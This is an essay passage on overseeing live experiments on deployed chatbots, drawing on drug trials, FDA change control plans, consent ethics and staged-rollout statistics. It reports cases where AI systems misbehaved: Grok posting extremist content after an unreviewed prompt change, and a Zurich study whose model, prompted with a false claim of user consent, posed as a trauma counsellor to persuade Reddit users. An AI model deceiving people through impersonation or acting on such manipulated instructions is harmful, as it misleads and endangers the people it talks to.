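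A drug company begins by writing a protocol, a detailed plan for the trial. The protocol states the endpoints, the outcomes by which everyone will judge the drug, and the company agrees them with the FDA before the trial starts. A review board checks the ethics of the plan. Fixing endpoints in advance stops the company from choosing a flattering measurement afterwards. Suppose that a useless drug has a 5% chance of seeming to improve any one measurement by luck, and that the company takes 20 unrelated measurements:

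chance of at least one false success = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Microsoft's Copilot team also wrote down its goals and guardrail metrics before each test. In the medical system, an outsider must also agree that the goals and metrics are the right ones. This outside check would matter a great deal for the warmer chatbot, because its makers might list return visits and thumbs-up ratings but leave out emotional reliance.

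The trials then expose people to the drug in phases. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives these typical sizes:

| Phase | People | Length | What the researchers study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 100 | Several months | Safety and dose |
| 2 | Up to several hundred, who have the disease | Up to two years | Whether the drug works, and side effects |
| 3 | Up to 3,000 | One to four years | Whether the drug works, and adverse reactions |

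The warmer chatbot's first test would include a million people, more than 300 times as many as a large phase 3 drug trial. A company that followed the phases of drug trials would start with fewer than 100 users and check for serious problems before adding more.

Small phases protect people against common harms but often miss rare ones. A trial of 3,000 people has about a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 person in 1,000. For a harm that affects 1 in 100,000, the rate assumed earlier for a week of the warmer chatbot, the chance is about 3%. A chatbot variant could pass all three phases and still cause 1,000 cases per week after launch. The FDA keeps collecting reports of harm after it approves a drug, partly because trials can miss rare side effects.

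Many large trials also have an independent monitoring board, usually made up of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, so the people running the trial can't compare the groups while it is under way. The board, however, sees the results for each group at planned meetings and recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. The company normally makes the final decision, but it would have a hard time explaining to a regulator why it had ignored advice to stop.

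Boards usually use stopping rules, because repeated checks produce false alarms. If a drug does nothing and the board tests the results five times at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one test looks significant is about 14%. Boards therefore tend to demand very strong evidence that a drug works before ending a trial early. They often act on weaker evidence of harm, because participants are the ones hurt if the board is wrong.

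The monitoring board looks like the easiest part of the medical model to transfer. An A/B test already produces separate results for each group, so the company would only need to let an outside board see them. A psychiatrist, a statistician and a consumer advocate could check each day for signs of distress among the warmer chatbot's users and the control group, and end the test if distress passed a limit agreed in advance. This wouldn't delay the test much, but it wouldn't satisfy the strict rule either, because the board acts only after people have been exposed to the variant.

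### Where the comparison fails

AI Now Institute points out that a drug is a fixed object. A company goes on making the same pill after the FDA approves it, but a chatbot may behave differently next week. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* warns that systems which keep learning after release could change so much that their original safety evaluations are no longer relevant. FDA experts take 6 to 10 months to decide on one drug application, while Cursor's training loop could produce 33 new versions of its model in a week.

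The FDA has a partial answer to this. The maker of an AI-based medical device can submit a change control plan describing in advance how the software may change. The maker can then release updates within the plan without new approval, but still needs approval for a new use. A plan for the warmer chatbot might let the company adjust the length and wording of answers as long as scores on emotional reliance stayed above an agreed level, but require it to submit any new personality for review.

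Another FDA shortcut, which clears a device more quickly if the company shows that it resembles one already on the market, has worked less well. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes the resulting "predicate creep", in which each device resembles the one before it, but over several generations the devices drift away from the use that the FDA first approved. Chatbot variants could drift much faster. If a reviewer accepted any variant that raised the rate of some harm by no more than 2% over its predecessor, the rate after 50 variants could be 1.02^50, or about 2.7, times the original rate. To catch this drift, the reviewer would have to compare each variant with a fixed early version as well as with the latest one.

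Drug reviewers also have a clearer question to answer, such as whether a pill lowers blood pressure by an agreed amount. Makers of general-purpose AI rarely make claims that specific. For this reason, the AI Now Institute thinks approval suits a finished product with a known use better than it suits a foundation model, which is where the Ada Lovelace Institute wants the main approval step. A chatbot fits neither approach well, because it is a finished product that people use for almost anything. A reviewer of the warmer version would have to consider suicidal users, people asking about medicines, and lonely teenagers, with no single measurement that covers them all.

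The contrast is less sharp for harms than for benefits, because drug trials also record side effects that nobody predicted. But trial patients regularly see a doctor who asks how they are. A chatbot user who is becoming isolated may tell nobody, and the colleague whom an angry user confronts isn't in the trial. After a drug is approved, doctors can still decline to prescribe it and insurers can decline to pay for it, but chatbot users usually have no similar protection.

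Better tests would help, though probably not enough. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reports the institute's later finding that evaluations alone can't determine whether products built on foundation models are safe. Even an honest and fully independent reviewer would approve some harmful variants, as the company's own staff do.

In the United States, a government reviewer could also face a constitutional challenge. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that drug-style approval for tools that generate speech looks like prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication. It recommends voluntary testing, shared standards and quick responses to concrete threats instead. The objection is much weaker against a reviewer the company appoints voluntarily, because the First Amendment restricts the government.

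### Two bad updates to Grok

Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show what a review has to cover to work. In the first, early on 14 May 2025, the company's chatbot, Grok, which replies to people publicly on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* includes xAI's statement that somebody made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one had bypassed it.

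xAI announced the next day that it had reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change, and to add checks so employees couldn't alter the prompt without review. It also planned to monitor the bot constantly, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI didn't say what happened to the staff involved.

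Less than eight weeks later, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update to software upstream of the bot, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, brought discarded instructions back into use. These instructions led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

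The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. In an apology reprinted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company said the underlying language model was not at fault. It said it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and would publish the new prompt. It also thanked the X users whose feedback had helped identify the problem.

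By xAI's account, one change was unauthorised and the other was a mistake, so neither was a live experiment. They still matter for the strict rule because each exposed the public to a new variant. In May the company had a review process but failed to enforce it. An independent reviewer wouldn't have helped if an employee could still bypass them, so the release software itself has to reject any unapproved variant.

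A software update introduced the July fault, so a check on prompt edits could easily have missed it. To catch it, a reviewer would have had to run the whole updated bot on a sample of posts, including extremist ones, and read the replies. This would have taken a few hours and probably exposed such a blatant fault. Publishing the prompts is a weaker safeguard because outsiders can object only to changes they can see, and often only after those changes are live.

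It is still hard for outsiders to tell how xAI checks its changes. In December 2025, *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* found no policy on the company's website covering self-harm or hate speech. The technical document for Grok 4, dated August 2025, described measures against large-scale harm but gave little detail about how xAI protects individual users.

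## The case for requiring consent from the people experimented on

Suppose a company builds a warmer chatbot and an independent reviewer approves it. Supporters of requiring consent would still object if the company tested it on a million people without telling them, because a reviewer can estimate how likely the test is to hurt users but can't agree to it for them. They think the company wrongs people by using them to learn something without giving them a chance to refuse, even if nobody is harmed.

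Someone can support requiring consent without thinking that most A/B tests are dangerous. If a doctor slips patients a pill to see how they react, the patients have a fair complaint when they find out, even if the pill was harmless.

### Rules for research on people

The US rules on consent followed serious abuses. In the Tuskegee study, researchers observed poor, rural Black men with syphilis and kept effective treatment from them long after it had become generally available. In 1974 the US set up a national commission on research ethics, which published *The Belmont Report* five years later. The commission derived the duty to ask for consent from respect for persons, the principle that people should make their own decisions if they can and be protected if they can't.

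Consent is valid only if participants have enough information, understand it, and agree freely. They should also know that they can leave at any time. The commission thought a volunteer might want to know considerably more than a patient would, because the volunteer takes on a risk that their own care doesn't require. A chatbot user in a test is in a similar position but hasn't volunteered.

The commission allowed researchers to withhold details that would spoil the study if revealed, but only if the secrecy was truly necessary, the undisclosed risks were no more than minimal, and the researchers had an adequate plan for telling participants afterwards, when appropriate. It also warned researchers to distinguish cases where disclosure would ruin the study from cases where it would only be inconvenient.

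Many US agencies share a set of regulations on such research, known as the Common Rule. Health Information & the Law explains that institutions must get a review board's approval and the participants' informed consent, and can't spend federal funds on the research otherwise. Most company experiments fall outside these rules because no federal money pays for them. They also tend to fall outside the definition of research, which UNC's *Human Subjects Research (HSR)* gives as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The maker of the warmer chatbot only wants to know whether to launch it. (The EU's AI Act does require consent for some real-world tests.)

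The regulations don't define "generalizable knowledge", as Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College notes in its guidance, so the boundary is vague. KevinMD (2014) pointed out that it also creates an odd incentive, because a company that experiments on its users and keeps the results to itself attracts less criticism than one that publishes them.

The commission didn't settle how its principles apply to live experiments on deployed models. It expressly declined to make policy on social experiments and left that to a successor. It distinguished research from practice, by which it meant treatment designed solely to benefit a particular person and reasonably expected to work. An A/B test isn't quite practice, since the company assigns variants at random rather than choosing what would suit each user.

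### Facebook's test of emotional posts

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, the page that gathers friends' posts, for 689,003 people. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. Some users saw fewer positive posts and others saw fewer negative ones. Each time a user viewed the feed, Facebook hid each post of the chosen kind with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user's ID number. For two control groups, it hid a similar proportion of posts at random. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' own pages.

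When people saw fewer positive posts, the proportion of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the proportion of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect, with negative words down 0.07 points and positive words up 0.06. The average person who posted wrote about 200 words that week, so the largest of these effects was about a fifth of a word per person.

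Adam Kramer of Facebook and two researchers with ties to Cornell University, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in June 2014. They wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. At the time of the experiment, that policy didn't mention research. Cornell's review board had decided that the project was outside its remit because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes.

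After an outcry, the journal's editor wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014) that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but that its practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Facebook and the lead author apologised. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) reports that the reaction surprised the researchers, the journal and the company.

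The tiny effect does not excuse Facebook for failing to ask people for their consent. It is a reasonable defence against the charge that Facebook hurt them, though an average can hide a larger effect on a few people, and the experiment measured the words people posted rather than their moods.

### A covert experiment that an ethics committee approved

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people state an opinion and invite others to change their mind. They posted in more than a thousand discussions and analysed nearly five hundred, according to Dataconomy (2025). The AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*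 reports that a second model guessed people's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts to personalise the replies.

The Decoder found that the researchers, in their instructions to the model, falsely told it that the users had given informed consent, then advised it not to worry about ethics or privacy.

The researchers reported that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the question was important and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They also said they had read every comment to check that it wasn't harmful (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The ethics committee had told them to comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university gave the lead researcher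 a formal warning but still called the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says researchers may skip consent if the risk is no greater than that of daily life, no other method could answer the question, and the knowledge is valuable enough to justify it. Participants should be told about the study as soon as possible and be able to withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, because they look after the community much as a school's administration does. She thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk, but concedes that she might not have foreseen this had she sat on the committee.

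This was university research, so it isn't typical of what AI companies do. A committee with the power to stop the study might have prevented much of the trouble, so the case is partly an argument for stronger review. But the moderators knew whether the forum would accept the experiment, while the committee could only guess. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand.

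### Shorter plans in Claude Code

In Claude Code's plan mode, the model writes a plan that the user approves or rejects before any code changes. In March 2026, a developer noticed that these plans had shrunk to terse lists. The resulting complaint, ramoz's *Anthropic, Do Not A/B Test My Workflow* (2026), led to a long argument on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

AI Productivity's *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users* names four variants: null, trim, cut and cap. The strictest variant, cap, limited plans to 40 lines, banned background sections and told the model to "delete prose, not file paths". The software recorded each plan's length, the user's variant and whether the user approved it.

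The Anthropic engineer who ran the test explained on Hacker News that newer models needed less direction, so shorter plans might let people do similar work while hitting their usage limits less often. The developer and a few thousand others had been put in the strictest group. Early results showed little effect on usage limits, and the engineer ended the experiment.

Users objected that Anthropic had given them no notice and no way to opt out, although some paid $200 a month. One commenter distinguished between testing an interface and testing the product of someone's work. Photoshop might reasonably try out a new button, but customers wouldn't accept it silently changing black to dark grey in their files. Another pointed out that an organisation measuring whether Claude Code helps its staff can't trust a bad result if some of them may have been in a test.

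Defenders replied that all big technology companies run such tests and that a language model's answers vary anyway. The second point is weak because random variation tends to even out over many plans, whereas a 40-line cap pushes them all in the same direction. Reading the plan also lets a person catch a mistake before an AI agent makes it, so a worse plan could eventually hurt people who have never used Claude Code. The engineer acknowledged that plans are partly meant to give users confidence in what the model is about to do.

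A short message saying that plans were temporarily shorter, with a button to restore the old ones, would have addressed most of these complaints. It would probably not have ruined the test, because knowing about the change would hardly have affected how much of their allowance people used. The comparison would, however, have become weaker as people switched back.

### Ways of asking

Companies can ask for consent in several ways, which differ in how much they bias the results and how much attention they demand.

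| Form | Who takes part | Bias | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Anyone the company selects | None from people refusing | Almost none, since few people read them |
| Notice of each test | Anyone the company selects | People may react to the news as well as the change | One message per test |
| Opt-out | Anyone selected who hasn't refused | Small if few refuse | Little, except for those who must find the setting |
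| Opt-in test group | Volunteers | Large if volunteers differ from other users | One decision, with occasional reminders |
| Fixed version | Everyone except customers who keep an old version | Leaves out the customers who most value stability | Customers must decide when to upgrade |

Relying on terms of service is convenient for the company, but agreeing to them barely counts as consent in the Belmont commission's sense. The terms rarely describe a particular test, few people understand them, and anyone who refuses them has to give up the product.

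An opt-in group is much better on these points, but it may not resemble the users who stay out. Random assignment within the group still gives a fair comparison for volunteers. If a proportion q of users stays out, the volunteers' result misses the average for everyone by:

error = q × (effect on those outside − effect on those inside)

Suppose the warmer chatbot raises the weekly risk of serious harm by 1 in 100,000 for people who take part in the test and by 5 in 100,000 for people who don't. If 2% of users opt out, the average increase across all users is 1.08 in 100,000, close to what the test would find. If only 5% opt in, the average is 4.8 in 100,000, nearly five times the test's figure. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of these two groups for chatbots, so the size of the real gap is unknown.

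Asking users to consent to every test soon becomes impractical. If a chatbot's maker tests ten variants a week, each on 1% of users with another 1% for comparison, an average user is in a test about every five weeks. Notifying users that often seems tolerable. But if the company asks all its users to volunteer for each test, everyone gets ten requests a week, and most people will stop reading them. Cursor updates its model so often that it could realistically ask only for standing consent.

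The US regulations offer a model called authorised deception, in which people agree in advance to join a study whose nature or purpose the researchers will hide or misdescribe. A chatbot user could agree to unannounced changes in tone and learn the details afterwards. OpenAI's promised testing phase for volunteers could work this way. The Belmont commission's standard would require the hidden risks to be minimal, so this kind of consent depends on a safety review to check that before the test begins.

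A fixed version suits a business that needs its tools to behave consistently. But customers who stay on it don't get improvements, including safety fixes. One commenter on Hacker News asked whether anyone would want to freeze a model for a year while competitors moved ahead.

Asking for consent first would defeat the purpose of some tests. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta system that chooses how to respond to suspected bots, for instance by blocking them or making them solve a puzzle. In live experiments, it reduced abuse by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook compared with an older system. Telling the bots' owners about the test would have helped them evade the system. Such systems can also harm ordinary users. Meta saw signs that its system was treating people on the mobile website too harshly, and an adjustment cut the number leaving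 by 68%.

As an alternative for experiments where individual consent is impractical, Ryan Calo's *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013) proposed that each company conducting large-scale studies of its customers set up a small committee of employees with varied training. The committee would judge proposed studies against agreed ethical principles. It could quickly approve a study clearly meant to benefit customers, but would examine more closely one that measured how many advertisements a cinema audience will tolerate before demanding a refund.

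A company's internal review board might well have stopped Facebook from hiding friends' positive posts, or at least asked why it wanted to. But the board can't consent on users' behalf, and its members work for the company whose experiment they are judging. The Zurich case also suggests that a board needs the power to reject experiments.

### People who can't give proper consent

Users' consent does little to protect third parties. Suppose a user agrees to try the warmer chatbot, which then encourages the user's anger at a colleague. The company can't get the colleague's consent beforehand because it doesn't know who the colleague will be, and the user has no right to accept the risk on the colleague's behalf. A rule that required only users' consent would therefore permit a test that endangered many bystanders.

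Hurst's idea of asking a community's representatives helps when there is a community to ask. Forum moderators could have spoken for r/changemyview, and a school could decide whether to allow a test among its pupils. But nobody can speak for everyone who might rely on code that an AI agent wrote. Research ethics has never relied on consent alone to protect such people. The Belmont commission wanted reviewers to weigh risks to participants' families and to society, which means limiting the danger to people who aren't asked for consent.

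Users in crisis can be asked for consent, but their agreement may not mean much. The commission noted that people can lose the capacity to decide for themselves and that others should reassess it periodically. Someone might join a test group while well in March and be suicidal by June. The company could move such users back to the current version as soon as it noticed signs of crisis, but it would have to keep counting them in their original group. Otherwise, a variant that drove people to despair would look safer than it was, because its results would exclude the people it had harmed.

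For research on children, the commission called for a parent's or guardian's permission and respect for the child's own objections. It also preferred that adults take on research risks first. Companies often don't know which users are children. Even if they did, leaving children out of the test would protect them only until the launch, when they would all get a version that nobody had tried on people their age. A company that excludes children from the test therefore needs to keep them on the old version until it has separate evidence that the new one suits them.

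### Whether comparing two acceptable versions wrongs anyone

Michelle Meyer's argument for corporate experiments is the most serious challenge to requiring consent. If a company is allowed either to make its chatbot warmer for everyone or to leave it alone, it is hard to see how giving each version to some users wrongs anyone. Few people would want to fill out a consent form before a company tests two shades of a button on them.

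The argument depends largely on whether both versions are acceptable. The Zurich researchers had no right to post as a fake trauma counsellor, so the argument can't justify their experiment. It only partly justifies Facebook's, because Facebook was free to rearrange the News Feed but would hardly have launched a version designed to hide friends' good news. It fits the Claude Code test best, since Anthropic might sensibly have given everyone shorter plans. Even there, at least one user in the strictest group found the result unacceptable, and Anthropic learned this from a public complaint.

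Supporters of consent can also reply that being free to change a product doesn't entitle a company to change it secretly. That is a good point, but it applies equally to launches. A programmer whose plans lose their explanations has the same problem whether Anthropic picked that programmer at random or changed the plans for everyone. The complaint therefore supports telling users about any change, experimental or not, that matters to their work or wellbeing. If companies had to announce both experiments and launches, they could no longer avoid awkward questions by skipping the test and launching on a hunch, as Meyer fears they will.

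## The case for limits that depend on the risk of each change

Supporters of risk-based limits want companies to review the riskiest changes most carefully. Telling users about a change doesn't make it safe, and reviewing every change for a month would waste most of the reviewers' time on things like new buttons. Under risk-based limits, most changes would pass a quick automatic check and go out the same day, while a few, such as the warmer chatbot, would get weeks of review. In either case, the company would show the variant to more people only as evidence of its safety came in. Medical regulators and software engineers have already developed much of the method for this, though seldom for harms like emotional dependence.

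### Sorting changes

A company could sort its changes by how bad the worst reasonably foreseeable outcome is, whether the company could undo it, how many users the change would affect, and whether it could hurt people who don't use the product. A new button colour raises little concern on any of these criteria. The warmer chatbot raises concern on all four, because it might encourage a user's suicide, a rollback can't undo a death, 100 million people use the product, and an angry user may confront a colleague.

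It seems safer to base the amount of review on the worst answer than on an average of the answers, and to use the number of users mainly to decide how slowly to raise exposure. Suppose a company lets its AI agent send emails without asking, and offers this to only 500 customers. The small number of customers would lower the average, although nobody can unsend an email and the recipients never agreed to anything.

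LinkedIn's engineers dealt with a version of this problem. *SQR* scores the risk of showing a variant to a share q of users as:

risk = |δ| × max(r, r₀) × max(q, q₀)

Here δ is the relative change in some measurement among the users whom the variant affects, r is the proportion of traffic it affects, and r₀ and q₀ are floors. Without the floors, a terrible variant would look safe if few people encountered it. For example, a variant that cuts a measurement by 20%, affects 1% of traffic and goes to 1% of users would score 0.002% without floors. With both floors at 5%, it would score 0.05%, which is 25 times as high.

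The formula ignores the sign of δ because LinkedIn had seen many apparent improvements turn out to be bad. A chatbot that made people talk 20% longer would therefore score as badly as one that made them talk 20% less. The formula leaves out reversibility and third parties, so people have to judge those. Before an automatic rollout begins at LinkedIn, reliability engineers and other staff check the risk level that the team has given its experiment.

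Facebook also reviews its own research. Two of its employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, described the process in a paper, which the Future of Privacy Forum announced in *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process*. They argue that existing ethical guidelines don't always cover the problems industry researchers face, and that companies should develop their own principles from the values in law and ethics.

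A company that writes its own criteria can tailor them to its product. Facebook's 2012 test of emotional posts, for instance, would look mild if reviewers asked only about reversibility, since users could still find the hidden posts. Reviewers who also asked about severity would have flagged it, because the test was meant to change how people felt and some of those people were probably depressed. The drawback is that the same company writes the criteria, sorts the changes and carries out the review.

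### Approving changes in advance

Many changes to a model are similar, so a reviewer who has approved the method for making one may not need to review others made the same way. The FDA's change control plans for AI medical devices work this way, under a law passed in December 2022.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts, and the August 2025 edition keeps them. The first describes each planned change, how often the manufacturer expects to make it, and whether software will make it automatically. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and updating the devices. The protocol sets the pass mark in advance, and the manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the latest one. If a change fails for a reason the manufacturer can't resolve,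 it records the failure and doesn't make the change. The third part assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

The FDA's invented examples show where a plan ends:

| Device | Within the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining that cuts false alarms and stays close to the original's success at catching real cases | A claim to predict instability before it starts |
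| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the stated minimum | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a group of patients named in the plan | The same retraining, judged against a different reference standard |

In the alarm example, the retrained model has become more capable and is no worse at its original task. It still needs a new submission because nobody had agreed how to test predictions. The ventilator example shows that a permitted change can fall outside the plan if the manufacturer makes it in the wrong way. Departing from a plan can be illegal, and the FDA may respond by seizing devices.

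The law also limits the drift that comes from comparing each device with its predecessor. A manufacturer that wants to show its new device resembles an older one must compare it with the older device as it was before any changes under the plan. But the FDA allows a comparison with the changed version once that version has gone through a later submission.

New tools would fall outside a chatbot's plan, as would a new personality. Cursor's five-hour training loop could in principle have a plan too, since the FDA will consider automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on how far those updates can go. The reviewer would then approve the reward, the tests and the boundaries instead of reviewing 33 models a week.

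Chatbots are a harder case than medical devices, though. The FDA wants plans to contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and it generally expects the device to keep the same use. A chatbot has no single use, so even a change to the length of its answers could matter in a conversation that nobody thought to test.

### Raising exposure in steps

A staged rollout can correct a poor first guess about risk, because each step depends on the results of the one before. When *SQR* was published, LinkedIn was running over 5,000 experiments a year. Its staff had used more than 300 different sequences of steps in 2015, and an average experiment took almost a month to reach everyone.

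*SQR* replaced these habits with steps of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. Each day, an algorithm estimates the probability that the risk of moving to each larger share is tolerable, and then follows these rules:

1. If it is more than about 99% sure that every larger step is too risky, it recommends going no further.
2. If it is more than about 83% sure that some larger step is tolerable, it recommends the largest such step.
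3. Otherwise it waits another day.
4. If it still can't decide by day 7, it recommends moving up anyway.

The variant then stays at 50% for at least a week, because two equal groups give the most precise comparison.

These rules favour speed. LinkedIn accepts up to a 20% chance of expanding a variant that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of holding back a tolerable one, because it has other systems for catching bad experiments quickly. That may be reasonable for a rearranged job advert. For the warmer chatbot, a cautious company would swap the two numbers and set the algorithm to alert a reviewer on day 7 if the results were still inconclusive.

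LinkedIn replayed 484 past experiments through the algorithm. About 71% reached 50% of users, in a median of 12 days, roughly half the time they had actually taken. The algorithm flagged the other 29% as too risky to expand. It flagged 9% of all the experiments at the first step, but flagged another 13% only after they had reached a quarter of users.

A small test that runs for a long time can also do more damage than a larger, brief one. In *SQR*'s example, a variant that cuts revenue by 1% runs on 10% of users for two weeks before anyone notices. A test on 50% of users would have detected the problem in two days and lost less revenue, since 2 × 50% is less than 14 × 10%.

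Daily or hourly checks raise the same problem of false alarms that monitoring boards face in drug trials. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019) describe Uber's solution in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*. Their test compares how well the results fit "no difference" with how well they fit a range of possible differences. To limit false alarms to 5% however often the company checks, the test raises an alarm only when the second fits 20 times better.

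The test assumes that observations are independent, but sessions by the same person tend to be alike. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimate the uncertainty by leaving out one group of users at a time and seeing how much the result changes. With hourly checks for a week, this method kept false alarms below 5%. A chatbot company would need a similar correction, since one user may have fifty troubling conversations.

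An *SQR* limit applies to each step, so a release with many steps could do more harm in total than anyone intended. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, add a limit on the whole release. The company chooses the total harm it will accept and the chance δ that it is willing to take of exceeding that total. It then divides δ among the steps so that:

1 − (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂)…(1 − Δ_T) ≤ δ

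Each Δ is the chance of overspending allowed at one step. With four equal steps and a δ of 5%, each Δ is about 1.3%. After every step, the algorithm estimates the harm so far and picks the largest next group that keeps the chance of overspending within that step's Δ.

Li and colleagues simulated five kinds of release 5,000 times each, with δ at 5%. In four of them, the algorithm exceeded its budget about 1.2% of the time. In the fifth, the variant became more harmful at every step, and the algorithm failed to control the risk of exceeding its budget because it predicts the next step from earlier ones.

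A user's dependence on a warmer chatbot might deepen in this way. The method also assumes that one user's variant doesn't affect other users. If someone with the warmer version picks a fight with a colleague who has the current one, the colleague's distress counts against the current version and makes the warmer one look safer.

### A budget for harm

Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, use one error budget for all the changes to a service. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that the product's managers set a target, such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully, and the remaining 0.1% is the budget. The team can release changes as long as some of it remains.

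*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) restricts releases when a service fails too often. A service with a million requests in four weeks and a 99.9% target has an error budget of 1,000 failed requests. If it exceeds that budget, the team stops all releases except top-priority and security fixes until the service is back within its target. If a single incident uses over 20% of the budget, the team must write up an investigation and create at least one urgent task to fix the cause.

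Product developers usually press for faster releases while reliability engineers resist, but when the budget is nearly used up, the developers start asking for more tests themselves. Google's monitoring system measures failures, so neither side can argue about the count. Google warns that the arrangement depends on the engineers having the authority to stop launches.

A similar budget for harm would limit the total harm from hundreds of small tests that each look acceptable. If every bad test caused ten serious cases and the company had to stop at 100 cases a quarter, it would freeze releases after ten bad tests.

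Harm is much harder to count than failed requests. A failed request appears in a log, but a user's worsening depression may not, and many people in crisis would have been in crisis anyway. The company would have to estimate how much more harm occurs among users who receive the change than in a control group, and someone outside the product team should do the counting. Thurgood's policy also requires a team to work on reliability if errors it misclassified would have used up the budget when counted correctly. A harm budget needs a similar rule, or teams would gain by classifying harms as something else.

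Different harms also need separate budgets. Google contrasts profile pictures that fail to load with a fault that shows one user's private contacts to another, which may justify taking down the whole service. A reduction in rude answers, however large, should not offset a suicide. For the worst harms the budget might be zero, so that one confirmed case freezes releases.

A Google team can loosen a target it finds too strict. That makes sense for uptime, where the company loses customers if it chooses badly, but third parties harmed by a chatbot can't punish its maker by leaving, so someone other than the maker would have to set the harm budget. The freeze would also need an exception for safety fixes, and a product team might then describe a new personality as a fix. Thurgood's policy sends disputes to the chief technology officer, who may be too close to the product to decide what counts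 as a safety fix.

A company that launches variants without a budget for serious harm still accepts some harm, but never has to say how much. Some people will find such a budget repugnant, because it sounds like permission to hurt 100 people. But the budget should be a ceiling, and the company should still drop a variant once it has good evidence that the variant is dangerous.

### A ladder for the warmer chatbot

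Suppose reviewers have tested the warmer chatbot offline and found nothing alarming. The company then raises exposure from 0.1% of its 100 million users to 1%, 10% and 100%, waiting at each step. Anthropic's promised soak periods would be waits of this kind.

The company needs a stopping rule before it begins. If its users resemble ChatGPT's, about 150 in every 100,000 will show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. At each of the first three steps, the company compares the variant's users with a control group of the same size. At the last step, it keeps 5% of users on the old version for comparison. Each week, it stops if the rate of these signs among the variant's users exceeds the comparison group's by more than three standard errors, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

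| Share of users | Wait | Weekly rise that stops the test | Extra cases if the variant adds 1 per 100,000 users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 week | 35% | 1 |
| 1% | 2 weeks | 11% | 20 |
| 10% | 4 weeks | 3.5% | 400 |
| 100%, less the 5% comparison group | 8 weeks | 3.6% | 7,600 |

In the first step, for example, the company expects about 150 such users in each group. The standard error of the difference is √(150 + 150), or about 17, so the company stops if the variant's group has at least 52 more. A harmless variant has at most about a 2% chance of triggering a stop over all 15 weekly checks.

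Under the ladder, everyone waits seven weeks for the new personality, compared with one week under the original plan. In return, a very bad variant might harm one person before the company catches it, where the original test would have harmed ten. Most of the risk before full release comes from the four weeks at 10%. Those weeks are worthwhile only if they reveal harms that develop slowly, and the company can look for those with less risk by following its first 100,000 users, who will have used the variant for seven weeks by the full release.

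The stopping rule has a serious gap, because a variant that adds one case per 100,000 would probably pass every step of the test. It would raise the weekly figure by only 0.7%, from 150 to 151. People therefore need to read a sample of conversations at each step, and a single clear case of the chatbot encouraging suicide should stop the test regardless of the totals.

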